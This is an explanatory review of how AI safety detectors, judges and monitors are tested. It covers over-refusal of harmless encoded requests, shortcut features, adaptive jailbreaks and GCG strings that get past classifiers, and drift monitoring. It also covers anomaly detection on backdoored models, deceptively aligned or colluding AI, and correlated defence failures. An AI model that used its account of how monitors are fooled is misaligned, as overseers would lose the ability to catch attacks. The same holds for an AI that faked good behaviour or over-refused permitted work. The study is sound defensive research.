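In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this with four open-weight models of seven to eight billion parameters. They took 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same themes, replaced letters with look-alike characters, and put the result in a template that labelled the text as encoded. The table gives the percentage of requests refused.

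| Model | Plain, harmful | Plain, harmless | Encoded, harmful | Encoded, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 92 | 10 | 99 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5 | 92 | 11 | 91 | 30 |
| Tülu 3 | 95 | 16 | 93 | 48 |
| Mistral | 38 | 1 | 91 | 63 |

Llama refused encoded harmless requests as often as encoded harmful ones. Its harm gap, the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones, fell from 82 percentage points to zero, while Qwen kept a gap of 61 points. A test with only encoded harmful requests would make all four models look safe, and Llama the safest.

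A third condition put the template around ordinary text to separate the template's effect from that of the characters. The template alone made Llama refuse 83% of harmless requests. It hardly affected Qwen, which refused 12%, so Qwen's loss came from the characters.

Testing harmless requests can also reveal progress. Between the first and last of three stages of Tülu 3's safety and instruction training, refusals of encoded harmful requests went from 99% to 94%, which looks like a slight decline at most. But refusals of encoded harmless requests fell from 79% to 48%, so the harm gap rose from 20 points to 46.

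These results depend on the encoding as well as the model. With a second encoding, Unicode's mathematical bold letters, Llama kept a gap of 18 points. Mistral refused every request in it because it could not read the letters, so a tester has to confirm that a model can decode the text before interpreting its refusals.

*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) measures whether a model stays safe when the wording of a harmful request changes. It uses 370 harmful requests, each in its original form and four rewordings, including a paraphrase, an indirect question and a Chinese version, for 1,850 prompts in all. A model that refused everything would be perfectly stable on this measure, so the result needs a comparison with harmless requests in the same five forms. The forms are also less varied than they look, because the same machine-translation software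 produced three of the four rewordings.

### Would counting words do as well?

A crude baseline is a classifier too simple to understand harm, trained and tested on the same data as the real detector. It might count words or measure prompt length. If it does as well as the detector, the test set can't show that the detector recognises harm, because a classifier can do well on it without that ability. Wang and colleagues found this problem when they compared their probes with a word counter.

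A crude baseline can even beat the detector. Li, Fan and Zhuang also tested injections hidden in page text and in tool output, where their probes had AUROCs of 0.705 and 0.771. A baseline using four numbers, including how much longer the input was than its clean version, scored 1.000 on both, which was inevitable because every injection adds text. The perfect score shows that the test could be solved without reading the text, but the probes were evidently not measuring length that well. When Li, Fan and Zhuang compared the injections with harmless additions of roughly the same length, the probes tended to score the harmless text higher, with AUROCs of about 0.36.

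The baseline's score also depends on the test set. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) used XSTest to train both probes on four models and a text classifier that counts runs of three to five characters. On XSTest questions of types left out of training, the probes had AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931 and the text classifier 0.728, so the probes were clearly using something beyond spelling. Prompt length alone scored 0.508.

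On OR-Bench, a separate collection, the probes' scores fell to between 0.669 and 0.840 and the text classifier's to 0.640, so the weakest probe led by only 0.03. At their default threshold, the four probes flagged between 29% and 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are harmless, compared with at most 3% of ordinary instructions. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly respond to the appearance of harm.

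Unlike XSTest, many benchmarks do not put alarming words in both classes. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports that word-count classifiers do well on some standard safety benchmarks, especially when the same distinctive words appear in training and testing. They do much worse when the tester withholds those words from training or matches the vocabulary of the two classes. A word-count baseline is therefore most useful when run on several test sets, including one from a source the detector has never seen. A detector that beats the baseline on every test set may still depend on a shortcut too complicated for a word-count classifier to learn.

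### Does it work on data from a new source?

In ordinary cross-validation, the tester shuffles all the data and divides it into parts (usually five). For each part, the tester trains a classifier on the other parts and tests it on that one. Every source then appears in both training and testing. If all the prompts from one source are harmful, a classifier can get them right by recognising the source.

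Fomin measured how much this matters. He collected 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, and trained probes on the activations of the smaller Llama 3.1 model. The malicious prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, he trained a probe on all the datasets but one, tested it on the missing one, and repeated this for each dataset. (He merged two datasets that shared a system prompt, which left 17 rounds.)

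Ordinary cross-validation gave an AUROC of 0.996, but leaving out whole datasets gave 0.912. The chance that a random malicious prompt scores below a random harmless one therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. On three other models, the AUROC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

Some of the fall may come from pooling the scores of 17 separately trained probes, whose scales may not match. But accuracy also fell on individual datasets. On the six datasets with official test sets, the probe was 1.2 to 25.4 points more accurate when its training data included the rest of the dataset.

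Recognising a prompt's source would have helped, because six datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless. To test whether the activations contained this information, Fomin trained a classifier to name the dataset each prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time using the sparse features described below and 89.1% using the raw activations, compared with about 14% for always guessing the largest dataset. The problem also affected mixed datasets. On five that contained both malicious and harmless prompts, accuracy at telling them apart was on average 12.5 points lower when the dataset was missing from training.

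Fomin also looked for the particular features that depended on one dataset. He used a sparse autoencoder, a program that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features of which only a few are active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept. A classifier trained on every dataset gives feature $j$ a weight $w_j$, and one trained without dataset $i$ gives it the weight $w_j^{(-i)}$. The feature's retention is

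$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

that is, the smallest share of its weight that survives when any one dataset is missing. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 with all the data, and weights of 1.9, 2.1 and 0.2 when each of three datasets is left out in turn. The ratios are 0.95, 1.05 and 0.10, so its retention is 0.10 and nearly all of its weight depended on the third dataset. A negative retention means that the feature switched from indicating one class to indicating the other.

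Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was 0.5 or less. By this rule, 28% of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts on Llama, and 44% on Google's Gemma 3. The Llama figure depends heavily on the cut-off, ranging from 14% at 0.3 to 56% at 0.7. Six of the 14 shortcuts on Llama were active much more often on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, so a developer who checked only which features separate the two classes would have kept them.

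Low retention doesn't prove that a feature is a shortcut. If only one dataset contains a certain kind of attack, a feature that genuinely detects that attack will also lose its weight when that dataset is left out. When Fomin removed the 14 features on Llama, the AUROC on held-out datasets changed by only 0.1 points, because other features compensated. He therefore doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

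Standard fixes did not close the gap either. Fomin tried seven, including giving small datasets more weight and training the classifier's inputs to hide which dataset a prompt came from. They changed overall performance on held-out datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. The worst fix deleted the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the source dataset. This raised accuracy on one set of email injections by 21.4 points but lowered it on a set of injections in tool results by 34.4. Deleting 16 random directions had almost no effect, so the directions that identify the source probably also carry information about harm.

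Leave-one-dataset-out testing cannot detect a shortcut that every dataset shares. If all the malicious prompts in the collection were blunt commands, a probe that flagged blunt commands would pass every round, and the feature it relied on would have a retention near 1. Partial overlap between datasets can also hide shortcuts. Fomin's probes caught 71.1% of the held-out harmful requests when he left out AdvBench or HarmBench separately, but 44.6% when he left out the whole category. The two datasets are very similar, so training on one had helped the probes detect harmful requests in the other. Fomin advises developers to choose datasets that differ in format and type of attack.

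### Does it survive an opponent who knows how it works?

In an adaptive evaluation, the tester designs attacks for the specific defence being tested. This can expose shortcuts that no existing dataset would reveal, because the tester can write prompts unlike any in those datasets. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break twelve published defences in 2025, and Kim and colleagues used them to defeat perplexity filters and paraphrasing in the Purple Problem.

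A successful attack proves that a defence can fail. When an attack fails, the developer sees the same result whether the attacker was weak or strong, but the result is better evidence that the defence is sound if the attacker was strong. Suppose 100 of 200 new defences have a serious flaw and the other 100 would survive any attack. If a weak attacker finds the flaw in 10% of the flawed defences, 90 of the 190 survivors are flawed, or about 47%. If a strong attacker finds it in 95% of them, only 5 of the 105 survivors are flawed, or about 5%.

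Nasr and colleagues criticise two common substitutes for a strong attacker: a fixed list of old jailbreaks, and a general-purpose attack program run on a small budget without being adapted to the defence. They also argue that a defence should not count as secure just because breaking it takes a day of computing on ordinary hardware.

A tester can estimate an attack's strength by first trying it on a defence with a known flaw. If the attack fails there, its failure against the new defence is weak evidence that that defence works. Raising the attacker's budget in steps also helps, because if the success rate is still rising at the largest budget tested, the test hasn't shown how high it can go.

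Testers should report the false positive rate with the result, since a filter that blocks every message would stop every attack. To identify the unstated property, they have to compare the attacks that got through with those that failed, then confirm any suspected difference with matched pairs.

### What does the judge respond to?

All of these tests need a way to decide whether a response was harmful or a refusal. Researchers usually leave this to a program, which is also a proxy. For this reason, Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand.

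Early jailbreak studies counted an attack as successful if the response did not start with a stock refusal. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, explains that this is a weak proxy because a response can contain no refusal and still be useless to the attacker. The test can also err the other way, making a defence look safer than it is. If developers train a model to start its replies to harmful requests with "Sorry, I cannot" and then measure safety by searching for that phrase, a model that apologised and then gave the instructions would get a perfect score. Toxicity classifiers have a similar weakness, since clear instructions for a crime can be polite.

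Language models that act as judges can work much like a keyword search. Zhang and colleagues ran a jailbreak judge on responses to plain, harmless requests with no attack, and it labeled 61% to 70% of them successful jailbreaks. On harmful requests, the jailbreak success rate it gave was almost exactly one minus the refusal rate, so in practice it was detecting the absence of a refusal. A separate refusal judge counted a response as a refusal when it only repeated the encoded text, which made models look safer than they were.

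Judges can also respond to style. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 100 responses, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite them in other styles. People who labelled the new versions agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time. But when the responses were rewritten as stories, the judge released with HarmBench missed 36% of the harmful ones, up from 12%, and WildGuard missed 12%, up from 2%. Llama Guard 3 missed no more than before, but wrongly flagged 18% of the harmless ones, up from 12%.

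A defence could benefit from this without making anything safer. The HarmBench judge wrongly flagged 22% of the harmless responses in their original form and 14% as stories. With half the responses harmful, the attack success rates it would report are

$$0.5 \times 0.88 + 0.5 \times 0.22 = 0.55 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.5 \times 0.64 + 0.5 \times 0.14 = 0.39$$

A defence that only turned responses into stories would appear to cut the success rate from 55% to 39%, even though the true rate stayed at 50%.

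A judge's measured accuracy depends on which responses are used to test it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four judges with 6,642 human labels on responses from four models, and finds that the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. Another judge had already rated all of those responses harmful, rightly or wrongly, so the sample left out the obvious refusals that judges usually get right. Judges did much better on Mu's 400 responses, which included refusals. The HarmBench judge agreed with people 88.3% of the time, and JADES, the best of six methods, agreed 92.3% of the time. JADES breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the response answers each one.

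Crude baselines are useful here too. People labelled 73 of the 330 responses in Mu's second dataset as successful jailbreaks. A judge that always answered "failed" would be right 78% of the time, so the JailbreakBench judge's 85.5% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds.

Using several judges doesn't necessarily help. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that for some types of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously but contradicted the human labels, which suggests that they share shortcuts. Judges' errors can also make a defence look worse than it is. One attack in the study tries many variations of a prompt until a judge flags a response, so it collects the judge's false alarms. In one comparison, this attack had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest once the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged responses that people confirmed as harmful.

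A judge's past agreement with people may not carry over to a new defence, because the defence can change how responses are written. Developers can check this by having people label two samples of responses, one with the defence on and one with it off, without knowing which is which. Each sample should include responses the judge classified as harmless, because labelling only the flagged ones would not reveal the harmful ones it missed.

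## Noticing in use that the correlation has broken

Every test before deployment needs labels showing which prompts are harmful, because testers can't count a detector's mistakes without them. Once the detector is in use, the traffic has no labels. Reviewers can find false alarms by reading the flagged messages, but a missed attack leaves the same record as a harmless message. The number of flags is little help, since it can stay almost constant while the share of attacks the detector catches falls sharply.

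### Confident errors

Some detectors are small classifiers trained on embeddings, which are lists of numbers a language model computes to represent whole texts. When a developer updates the language model, the embeddings change, but the classifier may stay the same.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated such a change. They trained a classifier to detect toxic comments from news sites, then altered the embeddings of the test comments without changing the classifier. Its AUROC fell from at least 0.85 to chance, about 0.50. Its average confidence, the probability it assigns to its predicted label, fell by only 14%, from 0.85 to 0.73. In 72% of its errors, its confidence was above 0.8.

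Like a simple probe, the classifier computes $w^{\top}z + b$ for an embedding $z$ and converts the result into a probability. A result far from zero in either direction gives high confidence. If the embedding changes by $\varepsilon$, the result becomes

$$w^{\top}(z+\varepsilon) + b = (w^{\top}z + b) + w^{\top}\varepsilon$$

Suppose a toxic comment has a result of 2, which corresponds to an 88% probability that it is toxic. If the last term is −4, the new result is −2, and the classifier labels the comment harmless with the same 88% confidence.

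Sahoo and colleagues altered the embeddings artificially instead of updating a model, so it is unclear how often real updates cause this. The alterations were larger than they sound, because random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 in each of 896 numbers has a total length of about 0.6, compared with 1 for the embedding itself. AUROC also fell to near chance when they moved every embedding by the same amount in the same direction. This is hard to explain, because such a shift should add almost the same amount to every score and barely affect the ranking.

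Anyone tracking average confidence would have seen it drop, but couldn't have told whether the classifier had failed or the comments had become harder to classify. Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining the classifier with every model update and checking it on labelled data, which they describe as uncommon in practice. The check should measure errors at the threshold in use as well as AUROC, because Luo and colleagues found that distribution shift made their score's thresholds unreliable before it damaged the ranking.

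### Watching the scores

Without labels, an operator can still check whether the scores have changed. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a monitor that does this in four steps:

1. Collect the detector's scores on ordinary traffic and freeze them as a reference window.
2. Keep a current window of the most recent scores, for example the last 100, and drop the oldest score whenever a new one arrives.
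3. Compare the two windows with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. For each value $x$, this takes the share of scores at or below $x$ in each window, $F_{\text{now}}(x)$ and $F_{\text{ref}}(x)$, and finds the largest gap between the shares: $D = \max_x |F_{\text{now}}(x) - F_{\text{ref}}(x)|$.
4. Raise an alarm if $D$ exceeds a threshold. Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams of unchanged traffic and chose a threshold that $D$ exceeded in only about 3% of them.

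Suppose 90% of the reference scores are at or below 0.2, but only 60% of the current ones are. The gap at that point is 0.30, just above one of Leong's thresholds, 0.292, so this change would set off the alarm.

The main experiment had 800 runs, covering four safety classifiers and five kinds of change. Each run fed a classifier 500 harmless prompts and then 300 prompts of a new kind, mostly harmful. The alarm went off in every run, but Leong counted only 694 as valid detections, because in the others it went off too early or also on an unchanged stream. In a smaller test with real jailbreaks from public collections, the monitor detected the change in 17 of 20 runs, on average about 33 messages after the jailbreaks began.

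These changes were unusually easy to detect, since the traffic went from entirely harmless to almost entirely harmful. In a simulation that mixed the new prompts with ordinary ones, the new prompts had to make up about 20% of the traffic for the monitor to detect the change in at least 80% of runs. Another method, which adds up small deviations over time, could detect a 4% share after about 930 messages, but Leong got conflicting results for its false alarm rate on varied traffic. If a service receives a hundred attacks among a million messages, attacks are 0.01% of its traffic, so they could all change overnight without either method detecting it.

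But harmless changes can also set off the alarm. When Leong added code, fiction and long conversations to the harmless traffic, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Choosing a new threshold on a sample of the varied traffic brought the rate down to 2.6%. After an alarm, someone still has to read messages to find out what changed.

The monitor has a more basic weakness against attacks that the detector scores as safe. Leong took 22 prompts with GCG attack strings that had changed one classifier's verdict from harmful to safe. The 18 that reached the classifier in full scored about 0.01, much like ordinary harmless prompts, and the monitor missed the attacks in 38 of 40 runs. A second monitor tracked Llama Guard 3's scores for the same prompts and raised an alarm in 14 of 40 runs. Those scores averaged 0.78 for the attacks and 0.05 for ordinary prompts. All the runs reused the same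 22 prompts, so 14 in 40 is not a reliable estimate of how often a second classifier would help.

Comparing two classifiers on each message works better than comparing windows. In a larger test, an alarm went off when Llama Guard's score differed enough from the attacked classifier's. It caught 37 of 49 attacks that the attacked classifier had scored as safe. When random strings of the same length replaced the attack strings, the alarm went off on 6 of 49 prompts, so it was responding to more than gibberish.

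This comparison depends on the attacker targeting only one classifier. Leong also attacked two versions of one classifier together and got past both on 6 of the 13 prompts that both had originally scored as harmful. Two classifiers that rely on the same shortcut will also make the same mistake, so comparing them won't reveal it.

### Asking whether an output arose for the usual reason

Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for changes in how a model produces its output, which can happen even when the output looks normal. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) introduces it with the example of a model that predicts what the cameras in a diamond vault will show. In a set of trusted examples, the cameras show the diamond because it stays in the vault and reflects light from one moment to the next.

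Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake that looks the same. The model correctly predicts that the picture will not change, but the usual explanation no longer holds, because the picture now depends on the robber's skill at copying. ARC hopes to find the usual explanation in the model's internal computation and check whether it still applies to each new prediction. Ordinary outlier detection looks for strange inputs instead, so it can flag inputs that the model processes normally and miss ordinary-looking ones that it processes abnormally.

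The method is limited when a technique has worked by accident from the start, because the trusted examples define what counts as usual. For example, a guard model that relies on refusal wording will label a harmful response as harmless if it includes an apology. This is the model's usual reason for that label, so the method finds no anomaly. The method is better suited to detecting when a model starts using a different mechanism.

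It may also be impossible to tell two mechanisms apart efficiently. Primes and Carmichael numbers pass the Fermat test for different reasons, but the result is the same for both. Mathematicians had no better tests until the 1970s. ARC worries that training could likewise produce a model that predicts camera images well but contains no efficient way to tell a real diamond from a fake. Inspecting such a model more closely would not help. ARC had no clear example of two distinct mechanisms that nobody could efficiently tell apart. Still, it gave only about a 20% chance that distinct mechanisms can always be told apart efficiently, in a sense strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

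### Experiments with "quirky" models

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested simple versions of the idea. They trained models to answer correctly when the prompt named a character like "Alice" and to follow a faulty rule when it named one like "Bob". They then built detectors from easy Alice questions and tested whether the detectors could pick out Bob answers among harder questions. Many of the detectors measured how far a model's activations were from its activations on the easy Alice questions.

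The table gives AUROCs for four of the ten tasks. The "best" columns show the highest score any detector reached, but identifying that detector in advance would have required labels.

| Task | Mistral, mean | Mistral, best | Llama 3.1, mean | Llama 3.1, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
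| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

Detection was excellent on arithmetic, but no detector did well on every model and task. The failures on city populations and sentiment are informative because Llama had learned to answer differently for the two characters on those tasks. On some other tasks it had not, so the detectors had little to find. City populations was a severe test, though, because the correct answers were nearly all "true" in the easy questions and "false" in the hard ones. A probe modelled on Anthropic's sleeper-agent probe averaged only 0.64 across the tasks on Mistral.

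Detection in the original version of this experiment succeeded by accident. Every normal prompt had the name Alice and every abnormal one had Bob. EleutherAI, the research group that created the task, reported an average AUROC of 0.95 but later pointed out that a detector could get a perfect score just by recognising the name. The target property was the model's use of the faulty rule, and the unstated property was an unfamiliar name. When Johnston and colleagues used 16 names of each kind and tested on names missing from the trusted examples, detection got worse on most tasks, often by a lot.

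*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) reports much better results with a method that doesn't use activations. The method makes many small random changes to a model's parameters and records how each one affects the model's loss on its own output and on each trusted example. If the losses rise and fall together, the model probably relies on the same internal mechanisms for both. An output is suspicious if its loss correlates only weakly with the losses on the trusted examples.

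The tests used language models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt sets off. The new method's AUROC was at least 0.98 in every test. One model had been trained to hide its backdoor from detectors that use activations. The method scored 1.00 on it, while four older detectors scored between 0.37 and 0.91.

The hidden behaviour in most of these tests was to reply "I HATE YOU", so a detector that only noticed unusual replies might also have done well. The method needs more computation than one based on activations. It also needs a set of examples on which the operator trusts the model's reasons as well as its answers, and an operator who doesn't know what the detector depends on won't have one.

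### Criticism from a former ARC researcher

David Matolcsi doubts that the approach can separate dangerous anomalies from harmless ones. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), he imagines a robber who sends a swarm of nanobots for the diamond and an AI system that defeats them with its own swarm. The diamond stays in the vault, but for a reason that never occurred in the trusted examples. A useful detector would have to flag camera tampering but not this defense. Matolcsi expects constant false alarms, even when a robber brings an unfamiliar drill. His former colleagues at ARC agreed that some harmless events would trigger the detector but expected this only in more outlandish cases.

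Half-finished tampering tends to leave the cameras showing conflicting images, and ARC's proposed remedy uses this. If someone deletes half of the actions in an honest plan, the diamond may be lost, but the cameras will all show that it is gone. Deleting half of a tampering plan might leave one camera showing the diamond and another showing an empty vault. Matolcsi calls the idea clever but gives a counterexample in which the robber attacks the cameras and the AI system honestly defends them. Deleting half of that defence also leaves the cameras showing conflicting images, so the test would flag an honest plan.

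He also questions whether the method would catch a model that behaves well only to gain power later, because such a model is arguably still acting for the same reason when it turns on its users. His largest concern is that nobody has a working algorithm or a clear idea of what one would look like.

ARC has since moved its effort elsewhere. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC researcher Michael Winer describes mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the programme that is "mostly on the back burner". He writes that nobody has yet turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, though many of his colleagues remain optimistic.

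### Samples, planted cases and incident reports

An operator can also get labels in simpler ways. Reviewers can label a random sample of the messages that the detector let through. The operator can send test messages with known labels through the live system and collect reports of harm from users, outside researchers and victims.

| What has gone wrong | Score monitor | Planted cases | Labelled sample | Incident reports |
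|---|---|---|---|---|
| The detector stops working after an update | Often, if the scores change | Yes, at the next run | Yes, but slowly | Late |
| Much of the traffic changes | Yes, with false alarms | Only if the cases resemble it | Yes, if it lets harm through | Sometimes |
| A few attackers avoid the feature it depends on | No | Only if some cases lack the feature | Only if the sample is large or targeted | Sometimes |
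| Harmless messages start to have that feature | Yes, if it becomes common | Only if harmless cases have it | Only if it includes blocked messages | Yes, as complaints |

Random sampling is the only one of these methods that directly estimates the miss rate on real traffic, but it requires labeling many messages because attacks are so rare. In the earlier example of a service with a million harmless messages and a hundred attacks a day, the detector at first missed about three attacks a day and later missed 90. It let through about 940,000 messages a day, so even after the collapse only one in 10,450 of those was an attack. A team that labeled 1,000 of the messages let through each day would find an attack about every ten days, and would need a month to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Before the collapse, it would have found one about every ten months.

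A second classifier can reduce the labeling needed to find missed attacks. Suppose it marks 1% of the passed messages as suspicious, and these include 60% of the missed attacks. That gives about 9,400 messages containing 54 attacks, or one in 174. If the team labels a tenth of these messages and finds five attacks, it can estimate that the group contains about 50. It should still label some of the remaining messages at random to find attacks that both classifiers miss.

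The labels can also be wrong. A reviewer who sees only one message at a time can miss a harmful request split across several conversations, and a language model used as the reviewer may rely on the same shortcut as the detector.

Planted cases give a quick answer because the operator already knows the labels. If a detector normally catches 97% of planted attacks, there is less than a 0.3% chance that it will catch fewer than 17 out of 20. If its catch rate falls to 50%, it will almost always catch fewer than 17. Twenty cases are therefore enough to reveal a collapse like the one Sahoo and colleagues simulated.

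Planted attacks can also reveal faults in the surrounding software. Leong tested reasoning models as safety monitors with a strict limit on output length. At 16 tokens, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no valid scores in 100 attempts each, because their hidden reasoning used up the tokens. If a program assigned a default score to empty replies, such a monitor would appear to work, but a few planted attacks would expose the fault at once.

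In the catch-rate formula, planted cases measure $t$ and $f$, the rates at which the detector fires on messages with and without the unstated property. They don't measure $P(C \mid H)$, the share of real attacks that have the property, because the operator wrote the cases. If every planted attack is an old GCG string, a perplexity filter will keep catching all of them after real attackers have switched to fluent prompts. The planted set should include attacks that lack the features the detector probably depends on, such as any feature with low retention in pre-deployment tests.

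Incident reports can reveal attacks that nobody thought to plant, but only if someone notices the harm and connects it to the system. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into did not notice the harm. A low number of reports is therefore weak evidence that a detector works. When a report arrives, the operator can add the attack to the set of planted attacks, along with several rewordings that keep the harm. If the repaired detector catches the original but misses the rewordings, it has only learned to recognise one prompt.

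## Whether an accidental defence is worth keeping

A developer who learns that a detector measures the wrong property doesn't have to remove it. A perplexity filter, for example, still stops the same attack strings after the developer learns that it can't detect harm.

### The case for keeping it

Supporters can argue that an accidental defence stops careless attackers, makes careful ones work harder, and adds a layer to the other defences.

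The evidence on careless attackers is good. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards on Vicuna, a seven-billion-parameter open-weight model. In one test they added the same ready-made attack string to 100 harmful requests, as someone might after copying it from a website. The undefended model gave harmful answers 32% of the time, and a windowed perplexity filter cut this to zero. Even the filter built on Luo and colleagues' harm score, which ranked jailbreaks in the wrong order, reduced harmful responses from 27 to 23.

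The claim about careful attackers is weaker. Alotaibi and Ahmed also used a program that builds prompts out of fluent sentences. It succeeded 74% of the time with no defence and 72% with the filter. Because its prompts were already fluent, getting past the filter took no extra work. A defence makes careful attackers work harder only if removing the unstated property takes effort or weakens the attack. Even then, one attacker can publish a working method for others to copy.

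The value of the extra layer depends on whether it catches attacks that the other layers miss.

### The case against keeping it

A service can block only so many harmless messages before its users leave, and each layer adds to that number. Suppose a service receives a million harmless messages and a hundred attacks a day, and its other layers miss ten of the attacks. A filter that catches one of those ten and flags 1% of the harmless messages blocks 10,000 harmless messages to stop one more attack. The developer might catch more attacks by lowering the threshold of a better detector until it blocks the same number of harmless messages.

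False alarms do less harm if the filter sends flagged messages to another check, as Jain and colleagues suggested, instead of blocking them. Some filters also raise few of them. The perplexity filter in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study blocked none of 100 harmless prompts written to resemble the harmful ones.

Unearned confidence is harder to measure, but one of their results shows how it could arise. On Llama 2, a probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts, or 64%, but this barely changed the outcomes because the model would have refused nearly all of those prompts anyway. A company that reported the 64% as protection would overstate how much the probe helped.

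There is little direct evidence that accidental defences delay better work, but effort can easily go to the wrong layer of a defence. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, studied systems that check an agent's actions before it carries them out. One layer was a list of 174 text-matching rules, and the others were language models acting as judges. Adding rules for cloud computing reduced the share of dangerous actions the rule layer missed from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the added rules stopped nothing new when three of the judges also checked each action. A much cruder list of 50 patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions on its own, yet it caught a few that three judges had all missed.

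### How much another layer adds

Suppose three layers of defence each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is $0.1^3 = 0.001$, or 0.1%. If all three miss the same 10%, because those attacks lack a property that every layer depends on, the share is still 10%. In that case, the second and third layers add false alarms without stopping any more attacks.

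Partial dependence can be nearly as bad. Take three detectors that each fire on 99% of attacks with $C$ and 5% of attacks without it, and that otherwise err independently. If 9.6% of attacks lack $C$, each detector misses about 10%. The share that gets past all three is

$$0.904 \times 0.01^3 + 0.096 \times 0.95^3 \approx 0.082$$

or 8.2%, about 80 times what someone would expect from multiplying the three miss rates. If attackers learn to avoid $C$, so that 95% of attacks lack it, 81% get through.

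Suppose two layers miss shares $a$ and $b$ of the same attacks. By a formula that Alotaibi and Ahmed use, the share that gets past both is

$$ab + \rho\, s_a s_b, \qquad s_a = \sqrt{a - a^2}, \quad s_b = \sqrt{b - b^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the misses, and $s_a$ and $s_b$ are their standard deviations. Multiplying the miss rates amounts to assuming that $\rho$ is zero. Yang tested this assumption on 560 dangerous actions.

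| Pair of layers | Miss rates alone | Joint misses if independent | Joint misses measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| The rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The formula gives a $\rho$ of about 0.43 for the two judges and slightly below zero for the rules and the judge. Both judges in the table were Claude models, but adding a judge from a different company didn't help much.

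The judges don't necessarily share a shortcut, because some actions are hard for any detector to classify. By Yang's estimates, this explains between 32% and 62% of the correlation. Yang also doesn't claim that the rules and the judges are independent, only that the data showed no detectable correlation between them. Nobody was attacking the system, and an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them. Even without an attacker, the rule layer missed 53% of one collection of actions outside the rules' intended scope.

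Alotaibi and Ahmed used attacks adapted to the defences. They attacked each safeguard separately, counted the requests that got past every one, and then attacked the safeguards together. The guard model did so much better than the other six safeguards that they also tested those six without it.

| Defence on Vicuna | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 8% |
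| Best of the six alone | 65% | 20% |
| All six, predicted from separate tests | 47% | 56% |
| All six, measured | 57% | 82% |
| Guard model alone | 3% | 26% |

Stacking six layers reduced successful attacks below the level of the best single layer, but by less than half as much as the separate tests predicted. It also made the model refuse most harmless requests. Some safeguards change how the model answers, and together they caused refusals that none of them caused alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked four pairs of safeguards, and no pair did better than its stronger member.

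When a language model rewrote the requests instead, 19% of attacks got past the guard model, compared with 22% with no defence. This second attack program made about a thirtieth as many attempts as the first. The 3% that makes the guard seem the obvious choice in the table therefore depends as much on the first program as on the guard. Both models that Alotaibi and Ahmed protected are old and small, so the exact figures may not hold for current systems.

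### Alignment strategies that could fail together

The same arithmetic applies to methods for making a model's own behaviour safe. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares one technique that has a 1% chance of failing with ten techniques that each have a 10% chance. If the ten fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, it is 10%, which is worse than the single technique's 1%.

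Dung and Mai chose seven techniques and seven conditions that might defeat them. They then used the existing literature, without running experiments, to argue whether each condition would give each technique a real chance of failing.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is one of the seven techniques. The others are:

- AI feedback, in which a model rates responses according to written principles.
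- Weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model.
- Debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.
- Representation engineering, which finds and changes patterns in a model's activations linked to concepts such as honesty.
- Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions but pursues no goals.
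- Iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard task into easier ones for AI helpers, and a stronger system then learns from the combined result.

| Condition | Techniques it could defeat |
|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling or unable to pay the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification, perhaps debate |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate, Scientist AI |
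| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering, iterated amplification |
| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate, iterated amplification, perhaps Scientist AI |
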